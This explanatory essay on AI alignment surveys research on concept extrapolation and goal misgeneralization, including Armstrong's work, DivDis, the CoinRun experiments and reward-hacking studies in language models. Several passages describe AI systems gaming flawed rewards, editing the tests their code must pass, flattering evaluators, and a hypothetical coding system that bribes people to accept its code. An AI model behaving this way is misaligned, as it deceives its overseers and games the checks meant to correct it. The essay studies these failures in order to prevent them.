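| Plan | Score for videos | Score for people | Average | Sum of logarithms | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only videos | 14 | 0 | 7 | −∞ | 0 |
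| Mostly videos | 9 | 3 | 6 | 3.3 | 3 |
| Equal effort | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.8 | 4 |

Each rule picks a different plan. Averaging lets a very high score on one candidate make up for complete failure on the other. Adding the logarithms of the scores, which Armstrong suggested on AXRP, rules out complete failure on either candidate and gives diminishing returns to success on each. Choosing the plan whose lowest score is highest is the most cautious rule, and an earlier method called inverse reward design uses it. Another advantage of the logarithmic rule is that the choice of units doesn't affect which plan wins. Measuring video in minutes instead of hours would multiply every video score by 60, which adds the same amount to every plan's total under the logarithmic rule but could change the winner under the other two.

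These rules work badly when candidates are exact opposites. In Filan's bank balance example, if one candidate rewards keeping the balance high and another rewards making it low from now on, their average is zero for every plan. Armstrong accepted that strictly opposed values are very hard to combine, and called conservative combination "more a placeholder than a full method". He also argued that arbitrary candidates tend to cancel out, because for each one that reverses a preference there is an equally arbitrary one that doubles it. But the cancellation isn't exact, since equal weights on the original preference, its reverse and its double give an average of two thirds of the original strength. The system would still aim for a high balance, but only because of the weights someone chose, which the combining rule doesn't supply.

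### Penalising states unlike the training data

Armstrong also proposed a form of caution that needs no list of candidates. If a system learns to tell happy people from sad people, everybody in its training data is human. Nothing in the learned reward then counts against replacing people with smiling robots. Armstrong's *feature-preserving reward* is meant to discourage this by penalising states that would have been improbable in training:

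(max R − R) × log Q

R is the reward the system learned, max R is its highest value in the training environments, and Q is the probability the training model assigns to a state. Log Q is negative for any state with a probability below 1, and more negative for rarer states.

The formula has a serious fault in that the penalty vanishes when R reaches its maximum, however strange the state is, because the first factor is then zero. Armstrong mentions adding a penalty to the reward instead, and R + α log Q, where α is a positive constant, avoids this fault. The table compares the two formulas using made-up values, natural logarithms and α = 0.02.

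| State | R | Q | Product form | Additive form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sad person | 0.2 | 0.1 | −1.84 | 0.15 |
| Contented person | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.23 | 0.85 |
| Delighted person | 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Smiling robot | 1 | 0.000000001 | 0 | 0.59 |

With the product form, the robot scores the same as the delighted person and higher than the contented one. The problem is worse if R can go higher in the new conditions than it did in training, because the first factor is then negative. The product of two negative numbers is positive, so the score increases with the strangeness of the state. A robot with R = 1.1 would score about 2.1, more than any person in the table. Strong optimisation pressure pushes R towards its highest values, where the product form offers no protection.

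The additive form ranks the robot below both the contented and the delighted person, but the order depends on α. If α is below about 0.005, the robot ranks above the contented person. If α is above about 0.043, the contented person ranks above the delighted one, because delighted people were rarer in training. A large enough reward can also outweigh any fixed penalty, so the additive form is safest when R has an upper limit.

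Neither form helps if the model has no feature that distinguishes people from robots, because Q is then no lower for a robot. Armstrong thought the feature-preserving reward was almost certainly too restrictive to be useful. For example, if the model includes the date, every state after training is improbable. He suggested adding robots to the training data as negative examples, or explicitly allowing some features to vary. A medical system trained on healthy people could then treat digestion and brain activity as separate, and concentrate on the brain. But each feature exempted from the penalty gives the system another way to go wrong.

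### Training models to disagree

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, developed DivDis, a training method that generates candidates and then chooses among them. Their running example is a program that learns from pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand. It could classify every training picture correctly using either the animal or the background. One labelled picture of a cow in the desert would show which it should use.

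DivDis trains a single neural network with several outputs, or heads, each of which is a candidate. Training minimises a weighted sum of three quantities:

- **Errors on the old data.** Each head has to label the training pictures correctly.
- **Dependence between heads.** On unlabelled pictures from the new conditions, knowing one head's answers should reveal as little as possible about another's. The measure of this dependence is *mutual information*.
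- **Lopsided answers.** No head should give nearly all the new pictures the same label.

Rewarding disagreement alone would not be enough, because a head could learn to give the opposite of another head's answers while using the same feature. After training, DivDis finds the new pictures on which the heads disagree most, gets labels for them and keeps the head that gets the most right. Lee and colleagues normally used two heads and 16 labels.

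In one test, the program had to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds after seeing only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. Lee and colleagues measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background where the program did worst. DivDis reached 82.4%, against 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble (a set of separately trained models). Choosing the ensemble's best member the way DivDis does raised its accuracy only to 36.0%. Labels are of little use for choosing among models that have all learned to look at the background. With four labels from the new conditions, DivDis also did better than two other methods with 128.

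The results were mixed. On photographs of tumour tissue from a hospital not in the training data, DivDis reached 90.4% accuracy, compared with 86.7% for the best alternative. On a set of celebrity portraits, its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%. A rival method reached 81.1% on the portraits when researchers could tune it using group labels, but only 40.6% without them.

DivDis also needs the right unlabelled data. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) compares it with D-BAT, a similar method, and finds that neither is best in every case. Performance depends heavily on how often the misleading feature still goes with the right answer in the unlabelled data. In the factory, if the new objects contain equal numbers of all four combinations of colour and shape, colour reveals nothing about shape, so training encourages DivDis's heads to learn "red" and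 "cube". If the new objects are all red eggs and blue cubes, colour reveals shape perfectly, and DivDis pushes its heads away from this pair even though the two rules disagree about every object. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) proposes a way to train disagreeing models without a separate unlabelled set.

### The CoinRun experiment

In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues applied the idea to a system that acts. CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent runs through a level, avoiding monsters and lava, to collect a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) had shown that an agent trained with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level tends to run there and miss the coin when it is elsewhere.

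Armstrong and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels of the original kind. Their system, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without receiving any rewards, and recorded the first 50 time steps of each. ACE used the recordings and the old data to produce two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

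One version of the agent, "prudent ACE", pursued the average of the two. For the other, a person looked at two pictures, each showing what one of the candidates would count as success, and picked the right one. The agent then practised for 100,000 time steps using the chosen candidate as its reward. The researchers tested all the agents on 50,000 new levels:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Gain over baseline |
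|---|---|---|
| Baseline, which just moves or jumps right | 55.50% | |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| Prudent ACE | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| ACE with one human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

The raw figures are misleading because an agent that ignores the coin still bumps into it more than half the time. Armstrong and colleagues also observed the agents' behaviour. In one level, the standard agent went past the coin and kept jumping against the right-hand wall, while the ACE agent turned back for it. This behaviour is better evidence of a changed goal than the scores are.

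The title's claim to have *solved* goal misgeneralisation is too strong, though. The best agent still missed the coin in 28.3% of levels. Armstrong and colleagues don't report how well an agent does when trained with real rewards for randomly placed coins, so it is unclear how many of those misses come from a wrong goal and how many from monsters and lava. They also tested ACE on only one game, and it is proprietary, which makes the result difficult to check.

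Varying the training data can prevent the same failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere in the level. This method doesn't require generating candidates, but the designers have to know in advance that the coin's position matters. ACE learned that the position matters from unlabelled levels, but only after someone had put the coin in different places.

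### What has followed

Since *Diversify and Disambiguate* and the CoinRun experiment, recent work has developed parts of the procedure separately. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a protocol that uses disagreement to choose training data for language models. A model writes at least two answers to each prompt, and several automated judges score them. Researchers put the scores on a common scale and train on the prompts where the judges disagree most. Judges may disagree more about long or difficult answers for reasons unrelated to the goal, so the protocol includes comparisons with equal amounts of training on other prompts. Judges that all make the same mistake won't disagree about it, so this method has the same weakness as the ensemble that looked only at backgrounds.

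Some theoretical work gives conditions under which extrapolation must succeed. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) considers attributes that can occur in any combination and proves that, under certain assumptions, models that are equivalent on a limited set of combinations are equivalent on all of them. For example, if ten attributes affect the outcome only singly or in pairs, models that are equivalent on the 56 combinations with at most two attributes are equivalent on all 1,024. But it is hard to know whether the assumption about pairs holds. If three attributes together have an effect that no two of them have, testing those 56 combinations would not reveal it.

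Armstrong's recent posts set out a research programme more than they report results. He now calls the aim *value generalisation*, and wants systems that recognise a relevant new situation, work out which concepts bear on it, and weigh those concepts to reach a decision. In *Value generalisation 2*, he argues that language models are good at weighing concepts but bad at noticing that they have been given the wrong ones. He told one of Anthropic's Claude models a story in which a scientist defines humans by their upright posture and lack of natural clothing, and a listener grabs a "fellow" by the neck and argues that he is too small, pale and stupid to be human. Claude defended the fellow's humanity. It mentioned the old story of Diogenes presenting a plucked chicken as Plato's "featherless biped", but did not consider that the fellow might be a chicken too.

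The example is weak evidence. Armstrong admits that the prompt was misleading, and many people would probably make the same assumption. One reader replied that someone in the room would see the chicken, whereas the model had only a few words to go on. Armstrong answered that a system that described scenes for the model would also fail somewhere, as self-driving cars still do in unusual situations. He conceded that people who expect steady improvement and people who expect endless patching can both see the evidence as strong support for their view. When another reader asked what the research would look like in practice, he declined to share all the details.

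### Is there a right extension, and would a system find it?

Armstrong is looking for any one of a family of adequate extensions that people could live with. Critics may doubt that a right extension exists, but he doesn't claim that there is exactly one. He told AXRP that concepts in physics tend to have a single clear successor, but that human values have no "true essence" to discover. His favourite example of success is the extension of "all men are created equal" to votes for women. Those who wrote the phrase did not intend this, but he sees a fairly straight line from one to the other.

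The example shows that people can extend a moral concept a long way, but it may not show how to recognise a good extension in advance, because the people judging the result already believe in votes for women. Armstrong accepts that judging whether a concept extrapolates "well" depends on values that also have to extrapolate. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* suggests that there may be no objectively correct way to extend our moral practices to, say, using pigs in medical experiments, but that we still care how they are extended, and that the way we want may be complicated and poorly understood. So even if several extensions would be acceptable, finding one may still be hard.

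Even if a good extension exists, it may not be among the candidates the system considers. Armstrong agrees that this is one of the bigger challenges, and says people wrongly assume he is mainly concerned with choosing between candidates. He thinks most of the problem is already solved if a system has both videos of happy people and actual happy people as candidates. He says he strongly believes, but has not proved, that a system with a good model of the world would find the second candidate, because explaining the training videos by real people's happiness is much simpler than explaining them by share prices or the moons of Jupiter.

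The experiments give limited support for that belief. DivDis and ACE found useful candidates when two obvious features no longer always matched in the unlabelled data. If two goals make the same predictions for every case in the data, a method that compares those predictions has no basis for separating them. When conditions change gradually, a system can collect unlabelled cases before it has to act on them. Under optimisation pressure, the unusual cases may not exist until the system creates them. A chosen candidate is also a new proxy. ACE practised for 100,000 time steps on a reward it had learned from pictures. An agent that optimised the same reward much harder might find states that look like success but aren't.

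It is also uncertain whether small experiments reveal much about powerful systems. Armstrong replies that he never meant to build up from image classifiers to advanced AI. He uses simple tasks to develop a theory, much as physicists use thought experiments, and would trust a powerful system only if the theory were solid. This is a reasonable use of toy problems, but success on them is not yet evidence of safety at scale. Large models also make testing harder. Armstrong points out that a model trained on enough pictures of wolves and dogs can pass a test about wolves on snow without extrapolating, because the test is no longer out of distribution for it.

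### Necessary and almost sufficient?

Armstrong holds that extending concepts safely to new conditions is necessary for AI alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) and almost sufficient. The first part of *Value generalisation Theory of Change* argues that it is necessary because nobody can define "human" or "suffering" precisely for all possible futures. A system that optimises a goal will search for unusual cases that score well, which is where an imprecise definition is most likely to fail. Armstrong argues that other safety methods don't avoid this problem, because they also depend on imprecise concepts. For example, a system made indifferent to being switched off won't resist, but it might still melt down the off switch to make a commemorative coin. To avoid this, it would have to understand what the switch is for.

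Armstrong grants that some limited approaches work to a degree, such as confining a system to very narrow questions, so the argument applies mainly to systems that act freely in new conditions. Widening the training data, as with the coins, might achieve the same end. *Broadening the training set for alignment* proposes including more types of decision and more contexts, but describes this as only part of a solution and notes that little work has tested it directly. Armstrong replies that any training set will always leave out some new situations.

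The claim of necessity also depends partly on using a label as broad as "model splintering" was. If Goodhart's law, wireheading and deliberately misleading inputs all count as failures of value generalisation, nearly every remedy counts as progress on it, and the claim becomes hard to disprove. Armstrong acknowledges that grouping these problems together is a judgement call and that the project might show them to be separate.

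The argument for sufficiency is that a system that generalised as well as people do would need only a short list of principles. In *The Lord of the Rings*, Frodo can understand that he must throw the ring into Mount Doom without being told not to rename his house "Mount Doom" and use the fireplace. But a system could understand what people meant and still pursue something else. Armstrong would address this by building generalisation into the system's goals from the start. When a reader asked how to verify that this worked, he replied "by construction and by design", given a good theory and a good algorithm. Neither exists yet, so the claim of sufficiency is a hope about what a solution would look like. He also expects the work to make AI systems more capable, and therefore more dangerous if the part concerned with values fails.

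### Goals that people have not settled

Asking a person worked in CoinRun because the researchers already knew that they wanted the coin. They had failed to express this preference, and one answer was enough to correct that. Asking is less useful when people's preferences are undefined. Someone who has never thought about the rights of a digital copy of a person can still answer a question about them, but the answer may depend on how the question is worded.

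One way to tell the difference is to ask in several fair ways and see whether informed people keep giving the same answer. This is hard because a system has to decide which facts an informed person needs, such as whether to mention possible insect suffering when someone asks about a new pesticide. Armstrong also points out that nobody yet knows what will count as pressure or trickery in some future situations. A system faithful to people's present views might lead them to accept a future they would later regard as a trick.

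For some unsettled goals, a compromise is good enough. Armstrong's example is how many lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth. Most people have no answer, but almost any answer they gave would lead to a world with both art and living people. In other cases, people may be able to avoid the question. They don't have to decide how to treat a race of willing slaves if nobody creates one. With the ventilator, doctors could neither compromise nor avoid the question. It was already in use, they could not leave it half on, and they had to act before people agreed on what death was.

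## Is goal misgeneralization a failure of changed conditions, of pressure, or of both?

In *goal misgeneralization*, a trained system keeps its abilities in new conditions but uses them to pursue a goal other than the intended one. The standard example is an agent in CoinRun that runs past the coin but can still play skilfully and reach the right-hand end of the level safely. The agent picked up "reach the right-hand end" as a proxy for "get the coin" in training, without anyone choosing it the way people chose GDP as a proxy for living standards.

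Goal misgeneralization involves both changed conditions and optimisation pressure, but at different points. Training rewards the goal and the proxy equally as long as the two go together, so a system may learn the proxy. The difference becomes visible when conditions change and the two no longer match. How bad the result is depends on how competently the system pursues the proxy, which is a form of optimisation pressure.

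### Two definitions

Lauro Langosco and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the failure for *reinforcement learning*, a method in which a system tries actions and training strengthens those that earn reward. The definition takes the training reward, R, to be what the designers want. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the system earns little of R in new conditions because its behaviour, though still capable, appears to optimise a different reward, R′. In the terms used so far, R is the goal and R′ is the proxy.

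Langosco and colleagues make "appears to optimise" precise by comparing two explanations of a system's path, one in which it was heading for some goal and one in which it was following a fixed rule without a goal. In a small grid, the comparison gave a probability of 0.9999 that a system was pursuing a goal when it reliably walked to where the target used to be, and 0.07 when it got stuck after starting from a new place. They admit that the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in larger environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that their definition also doesn't specify how little reward counts as "low". This matters in CoinRun, where agents often bump into the coin by accident.

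*Goal Misgeneralization*, by Rohin Shah and colleagues, defines the term for any learning system. The paper counts a system as capable of a task if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or some extra training, would make it do the task well. Goal misgeneralization requires that the system be capable of the intended goal in the new conditions, but behave in a way that fits a different goal. The system doesn't have to represent that different goal internally or want anything.

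The two definitions classify some cases differently. Suppose an agent can see a coin only when there is a wall right behind it, and a small amount of extra training would not improve its eyesight. It runs to the right and misses the coin. This is goal misgeneralization under Langosco and colleagues' definition, but a lack of ability under Shah and colleagues' definition.

### Lost abilities and flawed rewards

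A system can also fail in new conditions because its abilities break down. Shah and colleagues flipped one agent's observations upside down, and it got stuck near the edge of the map. This was a loss of ability because the agent was no longer pursuing any goal.

A flawed reward is harder to tell apart from goal misgeneralization. DeepMind (2020) describes *specification gaming* as behaviour that meets the letter of an objective but not its intention, as when a student copies someone else's homework to get a good mark. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) similarly defines *reward hacking* as what happens when optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. In both cases the designers rewarded the wrong thing, whereas in goal misgeneralization the system learned a different goal even though they rewarded the right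 thing.

Langosco and colleagues suggest distinguishing goal misgeneralization from a flawed reward by scoring the bad behaviour with the training reward. In CoinRun, the coin is worth 10 and nothing else earns anything, so an agent that runs past the coin to the wall scores 0. If the designers had instead paid 10 for reaching the wall, the same run would score 10, and the fault would lie with the reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) draws a similar distinction. Its example of a flawed goal is an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers.

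The test requires knowing what the training reward would have been, which is not always possible. InstructGPT, a language model from OpenAI trained on human preferences, gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that it was trained mostly on harmless questions, for which an informative answer was always good. But the people who rated its answers had instructions to put helpfulness above harmlessness, and they may have preferred answers like this. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings for such questions were inconsistent. Shah and colleagues therefore list the case only as a possible example of goal misgeneralization.

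*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) treats both problems as gaps between the true objective and a proxy, because it counts the choice of training data as part of the proxy. This fairly describes the designers' position, since they choose the levels as well as the reward. The distinction is still useful for repairs, because a designer who rewarded the wall has to change the reward, while one who rewarded the coin has to change the levels.

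### What the agents learned instead

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the CoinRun training levels, agents became much better at going for it, and randomising its position in more levels helped further.

They also looked at what the agent had learned. Their training method uses an *actor*, which chooses moves, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic gave its highest estimates at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made it possible to pass through the end wall. If the actor had been seeking the states the critic rated highest, it would have stayed at the wall. Instead, it went straight through all 114 times it got there. The critic had learned to assign high value to the wall and the actor had learned to move right, so even "reach the right-hand end" oversimplifies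 the agent's goal.

In a maze game, the agent was a mouse rewarded for reaching cheese. During training the cheese was always in the upper right corner, and the agent later went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. When the cheese's position varied within a region near the corner during training, the agent still relied on location unless the region was quite large.

Another version replaced the cheese with a yellow diagonal line in random places. The researchers then offered the agent a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, not counting those in which the line blocked the way to the gem. This is goal misgeneralization if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines, but good generalisation if they wanted it to seek yellow things. Nothing in training settled which goal was intended, so the example shows a goal becoming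 ambiguous in new conditions as much as an agent learning the wrong goal.

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) partly explains the choice of the gem, which looks like a preference for colour over shape, by which colour channel an agent uses to detect its goal. The researchers trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze. An image stores each colour as amounts of red, green and blue, and yellow is red plus green, so an agent can find a yellow line by looking only at the red values or only at the green ones. When the line was green instead of red, many agents preferred it to the yellow gem, while others still preferred the gem. The agents differed only in the random seed, the arbitrary number that sets a network's starting values and the order of its training levels. In one comparison, the choice of colour channel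 explained about half of the variation.

In a game with keys and chests, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it tried to reach the keys shown in its own inventory in the corner of the screen. It had learned to pursue keys, which were a means to the goal and came up more often in training than the goal itself.

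Shah and colleagues tested an agent that came from earlier research and had not been designed to fail. It had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know, earning a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, a partner sometimes showed the correct order, and the agent learned to follow. Shah and colleagues then gave it a partner that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed this partner too and kept collecting penalties, even though it could observe its past rewards and so had the information it needed to stop.

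### What conditions do and what pressure does

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain how a system can learn a proxy even though its reward is correct. They call a level *distinguishing* if an agent could pursue the proxy perfectly there and still do badly on the true goal. Suppose a coin is worth 1, every level is solvable, and 2% of training levels have the coin away from the end. An agent that always runs to the right and misses those coins averages 0.98, only 0.02 less than a perfect agent. Training that stops within 0.02 of a perfect score could therefore still produce this agent.

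The general result has the same form. If α is the share of distinguishing levels and training gets within ε of the best possible average, an agent that fully pursues the proxy can pass whenever α ≤ ε. The same agent does badly if the new conditions consist mostly of distinguishing levels. The theorem shows that such an agent can pass, but not that training will produce it. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour proxies that are easier to learn than the goal, or that provide rewards more often.

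Training is a kind of optimisation, but its pressure is on the true reward, and more of it can help. In the example, training to within 0.01 of a perfect score would rule out the agent that always runs right. Abdel Sadek and colleagues observed that much longer training made agents slightly more robust in one of their environments. If no training level separates the coin from the wall, however, both agents score 1, and longer training makes no difference. In the hiring test with power-law errors, by contrast, stricter selection caused the harm.

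Changed conditions then turn a harmless difference into a failure. Moving the coin adds no optimisation pressure, and the agent behaves as it did before. If someone puts the coin back at the end of the level, the agent succeeds again. A coin in the middle of the level is a new combination of features, just as a beating heart without brain function was when ventilators first made it possible.

When an agent pursues the wrong goal, competence can make the outcome worse, but how much worse depends on the environment. An agent moving randomly among the coloured spheres would usually have scored 0 or 1, while the agent that followed the misleading partner scored far below zero because it was so good at keeping up. In other settings, such as CoinRun, competence adds little harm, since an agent that runs skilfully past the coin earns nothing, the same as one that falls into the lava.

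In the examples so far, the change in conditions came from outside the system. Shah and colleagues also imagine a programming system that has learned to make people click "merge", the button that accepts its code. While its abilities are modest, the best way to get clicks is to write useful code. Once it can hack into banks and bribe the people who click, bribery becomes the best way, although neither the button nor the people have changed. They consider this story implausible as written, but in it the system's growing ability adds optimisation pressure, which separates the proxy from the goal as moving the coin did in CoinRun. Their experiments with grids full of monsters and trees also make changed conditions hard to distinguish from pressure, because the agents there alter their own surroundings.

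### Is "misgeneralization" the wrong word?

Some AI safety researchers think the name "goal misgeneralization" is misleading, because it suggests that a system had the right goal and extended it badly. They distinguish two ways in which a system trained to make people happy might go wrong. It might have a concept of happiness that matches ours in ordinary cases but also counts drugging people as making them happy. Or it might have a mixture of other goals that happened to balance out in training, and never have aimed at happiness. They compare this mixture to the result of evolution. Humans evolved desires that used to lead to children, but did not evolve a concept of reproductive success as a goal, so people who use contraception are not misapplying that concept.

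The complaint is right about the order of events. As far as anyone can tell, the CoinRun agent was moving right all along, rather than extending "get the coin" to new levels in an odd way. This fits the view that changed conditions reveal the fault rather than create it. The remedy also differs, because a wrong concept of happiness needs correcting in edge cases, whereas a system with a mixture of goals first has to acquire the right one.

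The case of the drugged people may not be goal misgeneralization under the 2022 definitions. If the reward counts drugged people as happy, the system is doing well on its training reward, and the reward is flawed. The mixture of goals does fit the definitions, since they require only behaviour that looks directed at a goal. A milder objection is that the word "misgeneralization" implies that one generalisation is naturally correct. Defenders of the term reply that programmers say their software did the wrong thing when it departs from what they intended, without assuming that any behaviour is naturally correct.

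Recent experiments suggest that learned goals can be consistent even when they are mixtures. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects with particular colours and shapes in mazes. Most agents trained on one object and then on another. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects and gave every object a score to predict which object in a pair an agent would choose. For pairs not used to calculate the scores, the scores predicted the more frequent choice 89.73% of the time, although training had never involved a choice between two rewarded objects.

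An agent trained on one object and then another still valued features of the first. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned to value the second object's other features less. Agents also tended to value shape more than colour, the opposite of what the yellow gem had seemed to show. Predicting which proxy a system has learned may therefore require knowing its whole training history, including stages that its designers regard as finished.

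### Cheating on a stated task

The term "reward hacking" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean exploiting a flawed reward during training, so that training strengthens behaviour the designers didn't want. It can also mean cheating on a task described to the system, for example by editing the tests its code is supposed to pass. The two often go together, because a system that earned rewards for editing tests will probably do it again.

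A flawed reward and cheating on a stated task can also occur separately. A flawed reward may teach a language model to flatter people, which involves no cheating on a stated task. Conversely, a model could cheat even if training always caught and penalised edited tests. If every training exercise had a solution, the model might learn to keep going until the task looks finished. Given an impossible task, it could then edit the tests, even though that would have reduced its reward in training. This would be goal misgeneralization, revealed by the change from solvable to impossible tasks.

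Seeing a model cheat doesn't show whether the cause was pressure on a flawed reward or changed conditions. Scoring the behaviour with the original training reward would help, but outsiders rarely have access to it. A developer who wrongly blames the reward may spend months closing loopholes in it when the problem was that training included no impossible tasks.

### Evidence from language models

In 2022, the clearest evidence of goal misgeneralization in a language model came from Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters. Shah and colleagues showed it ten examples in which a computer asks for the values of two unknowns and then works out an expression. Its instructions were to give the answer once it knew all the values. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it still asked what 6 was before answering. The experiment used only ten examples and no reward, so a system can pick up the wrong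 goal with very little optimisation.

Newer work studies language models that use tools. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 500 factual questions, where a web search helps, and 500 maths problems, where running code helps. In each training run, they added an irrelevant cue to all the factual questions, such as a label that looks like a web index entry. They then added the same cue to maths problems and counted how often the model searched the web.

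| Cue | Maths problems | Searches with the cue | Searches without it | With the cue, after training that penalised needless searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web index label | School level | 40.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Web index label | Advanced | 22.6% | 2.7% | 0.0% |
| "Reference" tag | School level | 21.3% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| "Reference" tag | Advanced | 9.5% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Instruction on answer format | School level | 9.5% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
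| Instruction on answer format | Advanced | 23.4% | 1.7% | 0.0% |

The reverse experiment had little effect. Placing cues that suggest programming on all the maths problems raised the use of code on factual questions by about 5 percentage points at most, no more than in some models trained without cues. Yang and colleagues attribute this to competence, because accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training while accuracy on maths hardly changed, so the model had learned when searching helps but not when code does. The cue's meaning also matters, since programming cues on factual questions raised needless searches by no more than 3.5 points. With only two tools to compare, the competence explanation is plausible but not established, though it fits a condition that Langosco and colleagues had proposed, that a system must acquire robust abilities before its goal can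 go wrong in this way.

It is debatable whether this counts as goal misgeneralization. The training reward depended only on the final answer, so a needless search did not reduce the reward if the answer was right. On school-level problems with the web index label, the model got 83.0% right, against 84.4% without the label. Judged by the training reward, that is barely a failure. With the instruction on answer format, accuracy fell from 93.4% to 81.6%, which is a clearer failure. The remedy was to change the reward. A second language model judged whether each use of a tool was necessary, and each unnecessary use reduced the reward by half the amount given for a correct answer.

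Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a purer case in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They taught a small model two roles. As "Alice", it answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and as "Bob" it did the opposite. At first it adopted each role about half the time. They then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A. Accuracy on those rose from 0.40 to 0.63, while accuracy on the same questions with label B fell from 0.40 to zero. The model could still answer the questions, but training had selected the Alice role because it did better on the training questions.

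Optimisation pressure made the hidden fault worse here, since the untrained mixture still answered some of the questions labelled B. But the pressure could have this effect only because no question labelled B affected the reward. The researchers also built a version that improved on questions marked 2025 when trained on them but did badly on questions marked 2026 and 2027. If a developer kept retraining it on current questions, it would still do badly on the next year's. Barzdukas and colleagues offer the models as proof that such failures are possible, but they do not expect natural failures to look much like this.

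Researchers have also studied how far trained behaviour spreads. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes training four behaviours into two language models under fixed standing instructions. The further those instructions were from the model's default persona, the less the behaviour spread to other contexts. Preserving the default behaviour during training confined the new behaviour and suppressed reward hacking while keeping the accuracy gains. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) discusses goal misgeneralization alongside *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on narrow material, such as harmful advice, makes it misbehave much more widely. The two are related but distinct, because the harmful advice was bad from the start, whereas the CoinRun agent's reward was right.

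The evidence shows that wrong associations can form and survive in language models, but not how often this happens in deployed ones, because researchers planted the cues and wrote the roles. Shah and colleagues had already warned that examples designed to fail are weak evidence of how likely failure is.

### Training on the cases that matter

If goal misgeneralization arises because too few training levels distinguish the intended goal from the proxy, the obvious remedy is to add more of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested how many are needed in three maze games, including a version of keys and chests. With ordinary training on randomly generated levels, agents pursued the wrong goal in two of the games until about 10% of the levels distinguished the goal from the proxy. In the third, 1% was enough. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

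Their alternative is to search for the levels where the agent has the most *regret*, which is the best possible score minus the agent's expected score. If a mouse always runs to the corner, its regret is 0 when the cheese is there and close to 1 when the cheese is elsewhere, so the search keeps finding levels with the cheese elsewhere. The agent has no regret in an unsolvable maze, because no agent could do better. A search for low scores alone might fill the training with such mazes.

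Training for *minimax regret* means looking for the agent whose worst regret is as small as possible:

minimise over agents (maximum over levels of regret)

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent within ε of this optimum is also within ε of the best possible score under every mix of the game's levels, so a shift from one mix to another cannot cause goal misgeneralization. This remedy uses optimisation pressure to search for levels where the proxy fails.

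Existing methods only approximate the ideal. With the cheese usually in the corner, all the regret-based methods avoided the failure when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The best one remained robust in all three games even at 1 in 100,000, but it relied on a program that computed the highest possible score for each level, and such programs are rarely available outside simple games. A more practical version estimates the highest possible score from the agent's best score so far. In keys and chests, agents seldom did well on distinguishing levels by chance, so this estimate was too low and the search missed those levels. In that game, ordinary training beat the more flexible of the two regret-based methods when that method used the estimate.

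The method also requires that the distinguishing levels sometimes come up, or that the search can create them by editing other levels. It then needs a correct reward in those levels, which is hard to provide for unusual cases. For example, a designer who has never decided whether the agent should pursue lines or yellow things can't compute its regret for choosing the yellow gem.

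## Does optimisation cause failure only by creating a distribution shift of its own?

In CoinRun, the researchers changed the conditions by moving the coin. An optimiser can also change the conditions itself, by selecting unusual cases or altering its surroundings. If it does so every time it causes harm, optimisation pressure is another source of distribution shift rather than a separate cause of failure.

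The argument for this view is that people fit or check a proxy on a limited set of cases, and optimising the proxy moves behaviour towards cases that are rare or absent in that set. The proxy is less accurate there, so the goal suffers. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain the failures of language models this way in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. They write that strong optimisation pushes a model towards outputs that its evaluator's training data barely covered, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score.

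The second step is nearly true by definition, because anyone who selects the top 1% of cases ends up with cases that used to be rare. The third step is an empirical claim about where a proxy's errors lie.

### Reward models under pressure

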